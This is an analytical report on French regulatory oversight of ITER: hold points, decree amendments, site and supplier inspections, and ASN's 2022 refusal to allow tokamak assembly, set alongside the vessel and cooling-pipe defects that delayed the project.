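The organisation sent ASN five letters about the slab between July 2012 and January 2014. *Décision no 2014-DRC-028511 du président de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (2014) records that the organisation had justified each point in requirement 174-09. ASN gave its agreement less than six months after the last letter.

The neutral beam cell took longer to settle, again over five letters, the last from February 2016. ASN's *Décision no CODEP-CLG-2016-025317 du président de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (2016) includes some of the figures the organisation supplied. The north wall would be 2.1 metres thick with no openings, and each injector would hold at most 150 grams of caesium. The injectors would contain no more than about 10 grams of tritium and 10 kilograms of radioactive dust, and the filters on the vacuum lines could hold about another 10 kilograms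 of dust.

A senior ASN official signed both releases on behalf of the regulator's president, so the commissioners did not have to meet to approve them. Each release permits the work "under the conditions defined" in the organisation's letters. The promises in those letters thus became terms of the permission, and a different design would presumably have needed a new agreement.

These two cases show how a hold point works when things go well. The regulator publishes its list of demands in advance, the operator answers over several rounds, and permission follows within months of the final answer. But the published decisions do not include the expert analysis, so they give little sign of how hard ASN pressed the operator or whether ASN came close to refusing.

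### Why the hold points come before steps that are hard to reverse

An operator can correct a design error far more cheaply on paper than in a finished building. Once the slab's concrete had set, engineers could support it only from below, as they did with the props of December 2021. For the same reason, the files required before tokamak assembly cover the vessel's resistance to sudden fracture, the ability of ultrasonic tests to find defects, and the safety margins for parts that nobody will be able to inspect later.

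The timing also makes it easier for the regulator to refuse. Objecting before a step delays the project, but objecting afterwards means demanding that the organisation tear out work that seven members have paid for. Those members will have strong reasons to argue that the defect is tolerable.

But the hold points apply to work on the site. The members' suppliers make the vessel sectors and magnets elsewhere, years before anyone installs them, and the licence has no hold point for their manufacture. The regulator may therefore refuse assembly after expensive mistakes have already been made. ASNR notes in its report on 2025 that the organisation was still repairing the first vessel sectors, whose dimensions were wrong.

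ASN partly covers this gap through requirement 174-67. Every three months the organisation must send a list of the purchasing, manufacturing, construction and testing planned for the next six months, and must identify activities that are "difficilement réversibles" (hard to reverse). It must also report construction-site defects every month. These reports give the regulator time to send inspectors or write a new requirement, but they do not oblige the organisation to wait for permission.

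### The amendments of 2015 and 2017

The 2013 decision originally set calendar deadlines for several documents. The organisation had until 30 September 2014 to provide test results for the detritiation system, and until 31 December 2014 to present the design and safety analysis of the equipment in the hot cell, waste and tritium buildings. It missed both dates and asked for more time only after each had passed, in October 2014 and January 2015.

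ASN granted the delay in *Décision no 2015-DC-0529 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 22 octobre 2015* (2015). It reasoned that late documents would not reduce the protection of people and the environment, as long as they arrived before partial commissioning. The decision replaced most of the calendar dates with intervals, so that the main files were due at least a year before tokamak assembly. This suited a project whose schedule kept slipping, because the deadlines would move with the work. It also attached more requirements to a single hold point, since the organisation now had to complete its files on detritiation, hot cells and transfer casks before it could begin assembly.

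The same amendment clarified what "assembly" meant. Requirement 174-07 of ASN's *Décision n°2013-DC-0379* (2013) originally made the start of "assembly of the tokamak equipment" subject to ASN's agreement, without defining assembly or setting a notice period. ASN found from experience that more precision was needed. The 2015 version covers assembly "inside the cryostat" and adds: "L’assemblage débute lors de la pose du premier équipement du tokamak" (assembly begins when the first piece of tokamak equipment is put in place). It lists examples of such equipment, including the vacuum vessel, the magnet coils, the cooling systems and the fuel pipes. The organisation must also submit its file at least a year before it plans to start assembly.

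In January 2017 the organisation asked for more time again. ASN set out its reasons in a draft for public consultation, ASN's *Décision no XXXX-XX-XXXX de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du XXXX* (2017), whose number and date were still blank, and adopted the amendment on 24 August. It moved much of what it had attached to tokamak assembly in 2015 to later stages:

- The safety analysis of the hot cell and waste buildings became due two years before beryllium, a toxic metal, arrives on the site.
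- The equivalent analysis for the tritium building became due two years before the hydrogen-helium phase.
- The detailed design of the transfer casks became due two years before commissioning.
- For the detritiation system, only a testing strategy remained due before assembly.
- For the test blanket modules, the mock-ups with which ITER will try out tritium production, an interim report replaced the full one.

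In return, ASN asked for an updated preliminary safety report two years before the first hydrogen plasma. It also made the requirements for entering the hydrogen-helium phase much more demanding. In 2013 the organisation only had to update its earlier files for that phase. Since 2017 it has also had to deliver its estimates of workers' radiation doses and its radiological zoning of the buildings. It had promised both in 2011 and had itself proposed deferring them to this stage. The adopted text is slightly stricter than the consultation draft. For example, it also requires a study of every workstation that specifies which tasks people will do by hand.

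Deferring the dose estimates carried a risk that ASN did not discuss in its reasoning. The doses depend partly on the shielding, and by the hydrogen-helium phase the organisation will have finished most of the building and the machine. If the estimates then turn out too high, it will have to add shielding or change working methods in a nearly complete installation. ASN required the studies before commissioning, which protects people from radiation but does less to protect the project from late and costly changes.

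### What the assembly hold point blocks in practice

The regulator has not applied the 2015 definition literally. A literal reading would bar the organisation from placing even one sector module in the pit without permission. When ASN refused to release the hold point, Nuclear News' *French regulator puts ITER tokamak welding on hold* (2022) described the missing approval as needed before workers could weld the vacuum vessel. ASNR took the same view in its report on 2025, by which time three of the nine sectors were already in the pit.

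The consolidated decision lists no amendment after August 2017, so a change in the text does not explain this. ASN and the organisation may have settled the matter by letter. The looser reading fits the purpose of the hold point, because a crane can lift a module out again, whereas undoing the welds between sectors would be slow and could damage the vessel. But each additional module in the pit would make a further refusal more disruptive, and someone who read only the decision would misunderstand what ITER may do.

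The regulator can also add to a hold point without rewriting it. In April 2026, ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (2026) removed the vessel from the rules for pressure equipment and required the organisation to include a list of the vessel's safety requirements in its answers under 174-07.

### How the government amends the decree

The creation decree defines the installation by a boundary drawn on a plan, so even a small boundary change needs a new decree. On 1 August 2025 the organisation asked to extend the boundary to include facilities that handle rainwater and non-radioactive waste water from the construction work. The minister responsible for the economy and energy sent a draft decree to the regulator on 23 December.

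ASNR's *Avis no 2026-AV-021 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (2026) gave a favourable opinion on ITER's new boundary in February 2026, with no further comments. Under article R. 593-48 of the environmental code, such a change requires a decree, which the government issues after hearing the regulator. The opinion therefore did not change the licence, and the boundary moves only when the government adopts and publishes the amending decree.

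The regulator can delay or reshape most of ITER's technical work by its own decision, as it did in 2015 and 2017, but only the French government can move the site's boundary. The regulator, the ITER Organization, its Council and the seven members all depend on the government for this, even when the change involves only a few metres of drainage pipe, has nothing to do with radioactivity and meets no objection.

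## Inspections of ITER

Between hold points, the regulator follows the work at ITER mainly by sending inspectors to the site. A host state's officials normally need permission to enter an international organisation's premises, so these inspections require legal arrangements in advance. Article 3 of the Headquarters Agreement, as printed in the Journal officiel de la République française, makes the ITER Organization's buildings, premises, archives and documents inviolable, wherever they are, and then sets out when French inspectors may still enter.

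### How inspectors gain entry

The French authorities draw up periodic "framework programmes" of inspections, which the Director-General must agree to. Each programme sets a minimum and a maximum number of inspections for the period, both announced and unannounced. The Director-General's agreement counts as advance permission for any visit under the programme, so inspectors can arrive without warning and still respect the inviolability of the site. By contrast, ASN stated in its report on 2023 that it did not disclose its inspection programme to other French operators.

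The Headquarters Agreement initially set a range of 5 to 10 nuclear safety inspections a year. After the first twelve months, which ended in April 2009, the French authorities could propose different figures. No revision is publicly known, and the five inspections ASNR carried out in 2025 would fit the lower end of the original range.

The maximum does not apply to inspections that the Director-General requests or that follow from an anomaly the French authorities have found. The agreement does not define an anomaly, and the authorities decide whether they have found one. Inspectors note some deviation from requirements on most visits, so they could probably justify an eleventh inspection easily. After such a finding, the Director-General's consent remains in effect until he and the authorities agree that ITER has made all the required corrections.

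The agreement also presumes consent during a fire or a similar emergency. For any other visit, inspectors need prior permission from the Director-General or his delegate. If he refused to agree to a framework programme, inspectors would lose their automatic right of entry for routine inspections. But he would breach his duty to cooperate, and France could respond with protective measures, up to a suspension in an emergency.

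The advance consent in Article 3 covers access to buildings and premises but does not mention archives and documents, although inspectors spend much of their time reading records. The annex partly fills this gap by requiring ITER to supply radiation protection data on request and allowing the authorities to take their own samples and run their own tests. In practice, ITER seems to give inspectors access to its files, because their letters discuss individual test records and deviation reports in detail.

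### The inspection of 19 February 2026

According to ASN, the follow-up letter after each inspection officially records departures from the rules, points that need further justification, good practices, and practices that could be improved. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 19 février 2026* (2026) is a typical example. It concerns an unannounced inspection on design and construction, and the deputy head of the regulator's Marseille division signed it eleven days after the visit.

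The inspectors began with a suspected fraud. In January, ITER had told ASNR that its checks of lifting operations on the site had found an apparently forged lifting plan, the document that sets out how a crane is to move a load. The load was not on the list of equipment that matters for safety, so the inspectors wanted to know whether the same thing could happen with equipment that was. ITER and the contractor had not finished investigating. ASNR asked for the contractor's analysis of the causes, and for the deviation report (the form on which ITER records a departure from requirements and its correction) once ITER had closed it.

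A second problem was that supports for the cooling water system, which are on the safety list, had the wrong dimensions. According to ITER's first analysis, the manufacturer had worked from an outdated drawing. ASNR asked ITER to send the deviation report once it had decided how to correct the fault and prevent it from recurring. It also wanted a thorough analysis so that the lessons could be applied to other work under way on the project.

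The other two requests were for information. Welders were attaching earthing supports for the future inner wall to sector 7 of the vacuum vessel. The inspectors still had questions about the purpose of these supports, so ASNR asked ITER to present the requirements the supports had to meet. The inspectors also looked at the glove boxes, sealed cabinets for handling hazardous material, for the system that will extract gases from the tokamak. The US Domestic Agency was still finalising the design, and ASNR asked to receive the technical requirements once ITER had approved them. The inspectors then toured the tokamak pit and the building that houses the microwave generators for heating the plasma.

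ASNR marked none of its four requests as a priority and did not order any work to stop. ITER had two months to reply and had to give a date for each commitment it made. But three of the requests were for documents that ITER or its contractors had not yet finished, and ASNR asked ITER to send them once they were ready, which left much of the timing to ITER.

ASNR promises to publish the follow-up letter online but makes no such promise about the reply. Outsiders can sometimes learn from a later inspection whether ITER kept its commitments. In October 2025, for instance, ASNR inspectors checked a sample of the commitments ITER had made after earlier inspections of contractor supervision.

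### Inspections in 2025 and 2026

ASNR inspected ITER five times in 2025. The ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025*, the yearly transparency report that French law requires of nuclear operators, describes what the inspectors examined each time. ASNR carried out at least three more inspections, all unannounced, between January and July 2026. The table lists some of the subjects examined.

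| Date | Theme | Subjects included |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Supervision of contractors | Safety requirements when one contractor takes over another's parts; behaviour of the lower slab during vessel assembly |
| May 2025 | General inspection | Design studies for a system to coat the vessel's inner wall with boron; a weld repair; preparations for testing magnet coils |
| August 2025 | Design and construction | ITER's new safety organisation; the system that removes tritium from water; a deviation in the positioning of vessel sector 5 |
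| October 2025 | Supervision of contractors | New responsibilities for supervision; possible material defects in a test bench; pipes for the vacuum system |
| December 2025 | Design and construction | Deviations in the vessel; separation of anti-seismic pads, detected in 2018; suspected fraud in the manufacture of safety-listed supports |
| February 2026 | Design and construction | The lifting plan; cooling system supports; welds in the vessel |
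| April 2026 | Supervision of contractors | Valves and pipes of the cooling system; doors of the tritium building |
| July 2026 | Handling of deviations | Welds on the neutral beam injectors; the choice of vacuum pumps |

The regulator seems to plan the year's inspections in advance. Its file numbers for the five inspections of 2025 are consecutive but not in date order. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 15 mai 2025* (2025) has the lowest number, and the ASNR letter on the March inspection has the fourth-lowest. The themes also change little from year to year. Inspectors examined design and construction in June and September 2024, according to ASN's *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 12 juin 2024* (2024) and *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 18 septembre 2024* (2024).

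Many of the findings concern records rather than hardware. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 23 avril 2026* (2026) reports that inspectors chose one installed valve from the tokamak's primary cooling circuit and read its manufacturing and test documents. The same person was listed as the checker on one document and as the operator on the record of the corresponding test. On that record, the checker had signed several days after the operator. ASNR doubted that the checker had verified the measurements, and it found similar problems in several batches of valves. It still judged the areas it inspected broadly satisfactory.

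In July, ASNR inspectors looked at the casings of two neutral beam injectors. One weld lacked a required record of its welding settings, and ITER had decided to have the weld redone. But the inspectors saw no sign that anyone formally checked records of this type. A test of the finished weld can reveal cracks, but ASNR pointed out that it may not prove that the weld meets every other requirement. Some deviation reports also covered several faults in succession, which made them hard to follow for anyone who had not worked on the problem.

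Such findings matter because ITER will have to rely on these records in its safety case, the documented demonstration that the installation protects people and the environment. Once radiation or other equipment makes a weld inaccessible, the record may be the only evidence of how it was made.

ASNR was more critical in its report on 2025 than in the 2026 letters. It concluded that ITER had not finished reorganising its safety and supervision work, and that ITER needed to improve the traceability of work that matters for safety, including the handling of deviations and the number of checks. ASNR also found that ITER was paying too little attention to the combined effect of the many technical changes under way. The two judgements are compatible because the letters usually assess only the few subjects that inspectors sampled on one day, and ASNR calls each examination "non exhaustif" (not exhaustive).

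ASN's inspections of ITER check only small samples. In 2023, ASN carried out 856 on-site inspections of basic nuclear installations and nuclear pressure equipment, 21 per cent of them unannounced. They took 2,458 inspector-days, or just under three per inspection. If ITER's inspections are of average size, five a year amount to about 14 inspector-days, on a site where some 6,000 people worked in 2025, up from fewer than 4,300 in each of the two previous years. If the range of 5 to 10 inspections a year still applies, it has not grown with the project.

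### Reported events

The annex to the Headquarters Agreement also requires ITER to report problems itself. ITER must declare without delay any incident or accident, nuclear or not, that affects or could affect the safety of the installation or of its radioactive shipments. The same applies if significant radiation exposure could harm people, property or the environment. It must report events that may involve sabotage or other malicious acts immediately.

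In its report on 2025, the ITER Organization lists no nuclear safety incidents and explains that none is conceivable yet because there is no radioactive material on the site. The lack of incidents therefore can't be used to judge the quality of construction. The regulator learns about construction faults from the deviations that ITER and its contractors declare.

Contractors at ITER use radioactive sources to take X-ray-like images of welds, so a lost source or a worker in the wrong place could cause a radiation accident before any tritium arrives. ITER stores the contractors' devices in a facility that the regulator authorised in 2017. In 2025 the people involved in this work received a low collective dose of about 21.8 person-millisieverts, the sum of their individual doses. The highest dose from a single operation was 144 microsieverts for a team of two. In February 2023, ASN inspectors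 also looked into the use of an X-ray fluorescence device, a tool for identifying materials, outside the rules that apply to it.

ITER may soon have to report environmental events as well. In April 2025 the regulator told all nuclear operators to declare any refrigerant leak of more than 100 kilograms as a significant event, as well as smaller leaks that add up to 100 kilograms in a year. The ITER Organization reports that it used about 480 kilograms of refrigerants in 2025 to maintain and refill its cooling and air-conditioning equipment. It does not say how much of this replaced leaked refrigerant, and its chapter on incidents mentions no refrigerant event. If leaks accounted for a quarter of the total, ITER would have passed the annual threshold.

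### Labour inspection

Labour inspectors enter the site under a separate protocol on workplace health and safety inspections, which the annex to the Headquarters Agreement required France and ITER to conclude. According to the ITER Organization, the French Parliament approved the protocol on 16 April 2010, and it appeared in the Journal officiel on 23 July. Of the roughly 6,000 people on the site in 2025, 1,311 were the organisation's own employees. Most of the others worked for contractors, which are subject to ordinary French law even though French officials may not freely enter the premises where they operate.

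The nuclear and labour inspectors cover some of the same subjects. ITER informs the labour inspectorate a week before each campaign of weld radiography, which normally takes place at night, when fewer people are on site.

### Components made in other countries

French inspectors cannot rely on Article 3 at the foreign factories that make the vessel sectors and other components, because the Headquarters Agreement applies only on French territory. The regulator instead inspects the ITER Organization at its suppliers' factories.

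ASN's inspectors first inspected ITER manufacturing abroad on 19 December 2013 at Monfalcone, Italy, where a company was making parts of the vessel. According to ASN's *ITER* (2014), they checked how the ITER Organization ensured that its safety requirements reached every subcontractor, and ASN called for better monitoring of the chain. In its follow-up letter, ASN praised the ITER Organization's openness. In December 2019, inspectors spent two days at the Hyundai Heavy Industries plant in Ulsan, South Korea, which the Korean Domestic Agency had chosen to make vessel sectors. ASN described this visit, like the first, as an inspection of the ITER Organization.

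Under this arrangement, the regulator can see the work and question the people who do it, but it has no authority over the manufacturer. Presumably the inspectors can enter only because the manufacturer and the Domestic Agency allow it. If they find a fault, they can make demands of the ITER Organization, which has to pass them on. As a last resort, the regulator can refuse to let ITER install or use the part in France.

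The ITER Organization has to supervise every level of subcontracting, but the manufacturer's customer for these components is the Domestic Agency, a separate legal entity. A demand from the regulator's Marseille office may therefore have to pass through the ITER Organization, a Domestic Agency and a main contractor before it reaches the workshop.

All five of the regulator's inspections in 2025 took place on the ITER site, so most of the checking abroad fell to the operator, the ITER Organization. Its inspectors work on behalf of the Director-General and are independent of the design and construction teams. They carried out 14 inspections that year, four of them at suppliers or agencies in Italy, Russia, the United States and India. Quality auditors also audited all seven Domestic Agencies, including the Russian, European and Indian agencies, which they audited remotely. The inspection of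 the Russian agency, which supplies parts of the vessel's upper openings, was also remote.

A remote inspector can read a supplier's procedures and ask about them, but depends on the supplier for any view of the workshop. This makes forged or careless records especially hard to detect, and the suspected frauds of 2025 and 2026 suggest that the risk is real. The ITER Organization now includes fraud prevention in many of its audits. Its inspectors concluded that suppliers and project teams generally took safety requirements into account, but that the organisation needed better traceability and better plans for supervising contractors. ASNR reached much the same view, which makes ITER's self-criticism somewhat more credible.

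Measuring parts on arrival is another check, but by then they are finished. ITER identified the dimensional errors in the vessel sectors only in 2022, after it had accepted the sectors. ASN had already visited two of the factories involved in making the vessel, but the stated purpose of both visits was to examine how ITER supervised its contractors, and a regulator with a few inspector-days at a factory could hardly have measured the sectors itself.

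## The 2022 refusal to release the tokamak assembly hold point

On 1 February 2021 the ITER Organization asked ASN for permission to start assembling the tokamak inside the cryostat. ASN refused on 25 January 2022. This was the third hold point of the construction and the first that ASN declined to release. It had released the hold points for the slab in 2014 and the neutral beam cell in 2016.

### The request and the year of review

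Requirement INB 174-07 demands a year's notice, and in its report on 2022 ASN treated that year as the time it had to examine the file. The refusal letter and that report both date the request to 1 February 2021, which gave ASN until 1 February 2022. ASN's report on 2021 dates the request to March 2020, which looks like a mistake.

ASN accepted the file for detailed examination in spring 2021, and its staff and IRSN's experts then held many technical discussions with the organisation while the design was still changing. When the organisation sent the file, it told ASN that it had not finished the structural design of building 75 or of the bridges that carry cryogenic lines, according to a letter ASN wrote after an inspection. The licence requires building 75 and two other buildings to keep meeting their safety requirements after an earthquake or an outside explosion, whatever happens to the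 bridges above them.

A week before the deadline, ASN's president, Bernard Doroszczuk, wrote to the organisation that ASN could not release the hold point by 1 February and that "l'assemblage du tokamak ne peut être engagé" (assembly of the tokamak cannot begin) (ASN, 2022). ASN had issued the releases of 2014 and 2016 as formal decisions, whereas this was an ordinary letter with no mention of a right of appeal. ASN later described it more mildly, writing in its report on 2022 that the file did not enable it "to adopt a position". ASN had found that the organisation had not yet shown the machine to be safe, which is different from ruling that it was unsafe. The difference mattered little in practice, because 174-07 has no clause that treats a missing answer as permission.

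### Neutrons, radiation and unfinished shielding

ASN gave seven grounds, and four of them concern radiation.

The licence requires the organisation to design ITER for a neutron fluence of 0.3 megawatt-years per square metre. The organisation's "neutron budget", its forecast of the neutrons that ITER will produce over its working life, exceeded that value, but ASN did not state by how much. At an average neutron load of half a megawatt per square metre of wall, for example, ITER would reach the prescribed fluence after 0.6 years of uninterrupted fusion, or about 47,000 pulses of 400 seconds. The organisation could remove the excess by planning fewer high-power pulses or by asking ASN to raise the design value, which would mean redoing the studies that rest on it.

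ASN also rejected the radiological maps. These show the expected radiation level in each room, and the organisation uses them to decide where people may go and for how long. According to ASN, the maps did not correctly account for the gradual build-up of activation, so they would underestimate radiation levels during maintenance late in ITER's life. ASN also wanted the organisation to estimate the exposure of people working in rooms next to the nuclear buildings, using realistic but cautious assumptions for each mode of operation.

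The ITER Organization had not finished designing the shielding that protects workers and the public from radiation. ASN objected partly because this left the protection itself unsettled, and partly because shielding is heavy and the organisation has to include its mass in the calculations for the structure that supports the tokamak.

The fourth ground was based on the organisation's admission that it was very unsure how much radioactive material an accident could release. ASN wrote of "produits de fission" (fission products), which a fusion machine does not make, so it presumably meant activated dust and tritium. If more material could escape than the designers had assumed, the detritiation system might need to be larger, as might the ventilation system, which keeps rooms at a slightly lower pressure than their surroundings so that air leaks inwards. The organisation had not yet worked out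 these effects, or those on discharges and waste. ASN warned that these effects could force changes to systems attached to the vessel, and so add weight.

### The slab and the load calculations

Two more grounds concern the computer model the organisation uses to predict how the building will behave under load. The organisation had not updated the model for its own design changes, including some from the preceding months, or for the further changes needed to answer ASN's other objections. The model also did not account for damage already present on the site, where the slab had come away from some of the anti-seismic pads beneath it. A pad that no longer touches the slab carries no load, so its neighbours carry more than the model assumes.

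The organisation had also left some severe events out of the model. After the Fukushima accident, French operators had to define a "hard core" (*noyau dur*) of equipment that would keep working in extreme conditions, including an earthquake stronger than the one used for ordinary design. ASN found that the model did not include an earthquake of that strength. The organisation had also left out certain combinations of loads, such as those from the escape of all the helium that cools the magnets. The liquid would turn to gas and expand several hundredfold, and the building would have to withstand the pressure and the temperature change together.

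These objections are hard to settle separately because the answer to each changes the others. A higher neutron budget means more activation, and so more radiation in the rooms around the machine. The organisation can protect people there with thicker walls or more steel. If the calculated radiation doubles, a wall needs roughly one more layer of the thickness that halves it. Ordinary concrete weighs about 2.4 tonnes per cubic metre, so thickening 1,000 square metres of wall by 20 centimetres would add about 480 tonnes, more than the 400-tonne ring magnet that cranes lowered into the pit in April 2021.

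The slab has to carry this mass and, in an earthquake, resist a sideways force that grows in proportion to the mass above it. If the calculated load is too high, engineers can remove shielding, which lets more radiation through, or strengthen a support whose concrete set years ago. Otherwise the organisation has to keep people out of some rooms or run the machine less. ASN asked what the organisation would do if it found it difficult to reconcile the limits on workers' exposure with the strength of the building, and how this would affect the way ITER could operate. A structural calculation could therefore limit the experiments, although ASN has no say in the research programme.

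ASN had postponed part of this check. When it allowed the organisation to pour the slab in 2014, it asked for a later, self-contained file on the design of the tokamak's supports, so that it could verify, before any equipment was installed, that the equipment would not overload the building. In 2022 it insisted that the organisation complete this verification, using the final design, before the release of the assembly hold point. The masses could not be final while the shielding, the radiation maps and the accident quantities were still unsettled, and ASN concluded that the organisation had not met the condition.

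### The misshapen vessel sectors

The last ground for refusal concerned the first two vessel sectors to reach the site, which had the wrong dimensions. Suppliers build each sector from four smaller segments, and according to ITER's *Annual Report 2022*, the factory welding that joined the segments caused the errors. The errors affected the edges of the outer shell, where automated tools are to weld one sector to the next. ASN saw no guarantee that the organisation's planned methods for making and inspecting these welds would work.

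The organisation detected the first errors in May 2020 but worked out their full extent only during 2022. ASN's inspectors looked into this on 1 February 2022, the day the organisation had hoped to have its permission. In the follow-up letter, ASN (2022) criticised the organisation for starting to analyse the causes late. Twenty months after the first finding, the organisation had still not approved any measures to prevent the same errors in the sectors that Korean and European factories were making in the meantime.

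The inspectors found similar delays with the pipes for the fuel system. The organisation's requirements called for automatic welding, but it had approved a procedure for welding by hand. It noticed the discrepancy on 8 July 2021 but did not open a deviation report until 25 November, and the welders carried on in the meantime. ASN described the handling of these cases as "un défaut de culture de sûreté" (a lack of safety culture), meaning that the organisation did not give safety problems the priority they deserve. In its report on 2021, ASN added that the organisation had not told it about the problems with the sectors' welds and weld inspections, but it still rated the construction site as relatively satisfactory overall.

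### What the organisation told the public

In the letter, ASN suggested that the organisation carry out a thorough design review, which would benefit from outside contributions, once the design of all the equipment associated with the vessel was stable. The organisation should apply again only after that review, with a new self-contained file presenting the finished design and all the demonstrations that 174-07 requires.

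The organisation published its own account a month later in *The next step in ITER licensing*, an article by its head of safety and quality (Perrier, 2022). Perrier wrote that ASN had "requested some further clarifications" and that such exchanges are normal for a first-of-a-kind machine. He said the organisation would model the slab further, explain its radiation maps and provide more analysis of the welding, to take account of what he called "some limited dimensional nonconformities".

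Perrier's article is accurate but omits much of what ASN wrote. It does not mention the design review, the new file, or that the neutron budget exceeded the design value. It also leaves out that the organisation had not finished the shielding and did not know how much radioactive material an accident could release. The word "limited" was also optimistic. Nuclear Engineering International later reported that engineers expected to add about 73 kilograms of weld metal to one of the two sectors and 100 kilograms to the other. A third sector, which arrived in April 2022, needed about 400 kilograms.

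The organisation's timetable shows that it read the letter as a request for additional information. World Nuclear News, which based much of its report on the organisation's account, quoted the organisation's goal of providing "all answers" by the end of April. Perrier promised key answers during the second quarter, and the Director-General, Bernard Bigot, hoped that ASN would then have time to release the hold point without delaying assembly. The organisation would hardly have expected to finish the design, have outsiders review it and write a new file in three months. By the end of 2025 it had still not reapplied.

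Tone explains part of the difference. Doroszczuk phrased his main demands politely ("je vous invite", I invite you) and did not formally order a design review, so his letter could be read as a list of questions. But he also stated that assembly could not begin, which the organisation's newsletter presented as an ordinary step in licensing.

### What the refusal prevented

Read literally, ASN's *Décision no 2013-DC-0379* (2013) treats assembly as beginning with the first piece of tokamak equipment, including magnet coils. But Perrier wrote only that the organisation could not begin welding the first two vessel sectors together in the pit.

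By the written definition, the organisation had started assembly long before ASN answered. It placed two ring magnets, 10 and 17 metres across, in the pit in April and September 2021, while ASN was still examining its request, according to its safety report for that year (ITER, 2024). The first of 18 smaller correction coils followed in October. The definition does not distinguish between temporary and final positions, so it covers the first ring magnet even though that magnet will rest on temporary supports for several years, until the vessel is complete.

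ITER's *Corporate Highlights*, from the annual report on 2021, offers another explanation. It says ASN defined the start of assembly as an activity "that would be difficult to reverse", meaning the first weld between two sectors. The organisation did not name the document in which ASN gave this definition, and the words are not in requirement 174-07. A similar phrase appears in requirement 174-67, but it is used only to specify which activities the organisation must flag in its quarterly reports.

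ASN's behaviour nevertheless supports the organisation's reading. In the refusal letter, ASN separately urged the organisation to avoid doing anything to the misshapen sectors that would be hard to reverse, so that it could still repair them before welding. This advice would have been largely unnecessary if the refusal already barred the organisation from putting a sector in the pit. The organisation lowered the first sector module on 11 May 2022, and ASN mentioned this in its report on 2022 without calling it a breach.

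In practice, the refusal prevented the organisation from welding the vessel together but allowed it to keep placing magnets and sector modules. ASNR could go back to the written definition, but it would struggle to justify this after years of allowing the work. The organisation plans to ask for changes to the 2013 decision, which would give ASNR an opportunity to correct the wording.

The looser reading also proved expensive. In May 2022 the organisation lowered a module containing sector 6, one of the two sectors that ASN had described as misshapen in January. The lift took a 50-person team and months of planning. The load weighed 1,380 tonnes with its rigging, close to the cranes' limit of 1,500, and cleared the concrete wall around the pit by only 20 centimetres. In its press release, ITER (2022) celebrated the lift as a major milestone and did not mention the hold point or the errors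 in the sector. The organisation later had to lift the module out again, so the placement was reversible, as the looser reading assumes, but only through another difficult and expensive operation.

### The cracked pipes and the halt of November 2022

By then the organisation had another problem, which ASN does not mention in its letter. The thermal shield, a set of silver-coated panels between the vessel and the magnets, keeps heat away from the magnets. About 23 kilometres of cooling pipe run across its surface. According to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026), helium tests at the end of 2021 revealed a leak, and investigators then found cracks of up to 2.2 millimetres (the article does not specify whether this is depth or length).

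The cause was stress corrosion cracking, in which metal under tension slowly cracks when a corrosive chemical is present. According to the organisation's annual report for 2022, the chemical was chlorine residue near the pipe welds, and the tension came from how workers had bent the pipes and welded them to the panels. Because the reaction is slow, pipes that were still sound might crack later, perhaps after the vessel and magnets had blocked access to them. The organisation therefore decided to replace all the cooling pipes.

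Bigot died on 14 May 2022, three days after the lift. In September the Council appointed Pietro Barabaschi to succeed him. Barabaschi began by surveying the project's condition, and in November the organisation announced that it was halting assembly of the vessel. It had planned to correct the shape of the installed sector inside the pit, but Barabaschi said in World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* that this was now pointless because workers had to take the module apart to reach the pipes. "We have no other solution but to remove it," he said.

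Nuclear News' *ITER leaders outline plan for component repairs and replacements* (2023) reported in January 2023 that the organisation had detected these problems more than a year earlier but had made them public less than two months before. Barabaschi insisted that there was "no scandal here", but in the annual report on 2022 he and the chair of the Council, Massimo Garribba, both called for a change of culture. Barabaschi wanted anyone on the project to be able to flag technical problems early, and Garribba wrote of a "culture of transparency". ASN had made a similar request in its own report on 2022, telling the organisation to inform it promptly and fully.

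### What delayed the project

At least five causes of delay overlapped between 2020 and 2022, and they are easy to confuse because the refusal and the defects involve some of the same components.

| Cause | When it arose | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Early 2020 | Work continued on the site, but factories closed for periods, specialists and inspectors travelled less, and sea transport was harder to arrange |
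| First-of-a-kind manufacturing | Before the refusal | Parts on which the whole schedule depended, including Europe's five vessel sectors, arrived later than planned |
| Misshapen sectors | First errors detected in May 2020 | All three sectors on the site in 2022 needed repair before workers could weld them |
| Cracked cooling pipes | Leak found at the end of 2021 | The organisation had to replace all the pipes and take the first module out of the pit |
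| ASN's refusal | January 2022 | The organisation could not weld sectors together |

ITER's schedule was already slipping before ASN refused to release the hold point. In June 2021 the Council asked the organisation to update the 2016 schedule, and in November it asked for a new roadmap but still wanted full-power operation to begin in 2035. The organisation conceded in its 2021 annual report that part of the pandemic delay was "incompressible". In its own report on 2021, ASN also described the target of a first plasma by 2025 as already pushed back.

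In the annual report on 2022, Garribba attributed the delays to supply problems during the pandemic, slow manufacturing and difficulties in assembly, and he expected the defects in the vessel and thermal shield to add to them. He did not mention the refusal. Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays* (2022) gave similar causes and added the uncertainty caused by Russia's war in Ukraine. Garribba's omission is some evidence that the refusal was not a major cause of delay, since a chair who had to explain years of delay to seven members would have been tempted to spread the blame. However, the Council might have had diplomatic reasons not to blame the regulator, whose agreement the project still needed.

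The order of events supports him. The organisation needed two modules in the pit before it could weld two sectors together. Perrier wrote in February 2022 that the second module would take several months to complete, and that lowering it and preparing for welding would take more time. In November 2022 the second module was still in its assembly frame, and the organisation then stopped because of the defects. So the refusal probably did not delay any welding in 2022. It may have caused other delays, for instance by taking engineers away from other tasks, but the published accounts do not measure this.

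### Whether ASN stopped a mistake

The case that ASN held ITER back unreasonably rests mainly on the design grounds for its refusal. ASN wanted a finished design for an experimental machine whose builders were still learning from the first components. It also seemed to go back on its concessions. In 2017 it had deferred the workers' dose estimates and the radiological zoning until well after assembly, yet in 2022 it refused to release assembly partly because the radiation maps did not show that the ITER organisation had workers' exposure under control. The organisation could fairly have complained that ASN wanted an answer earlier than agreed. It later told ASN that it had difficulty producing a conclusive safety case for ITER's whole lifetime, which suggests that ASN was asking for something nobody could yet supply.

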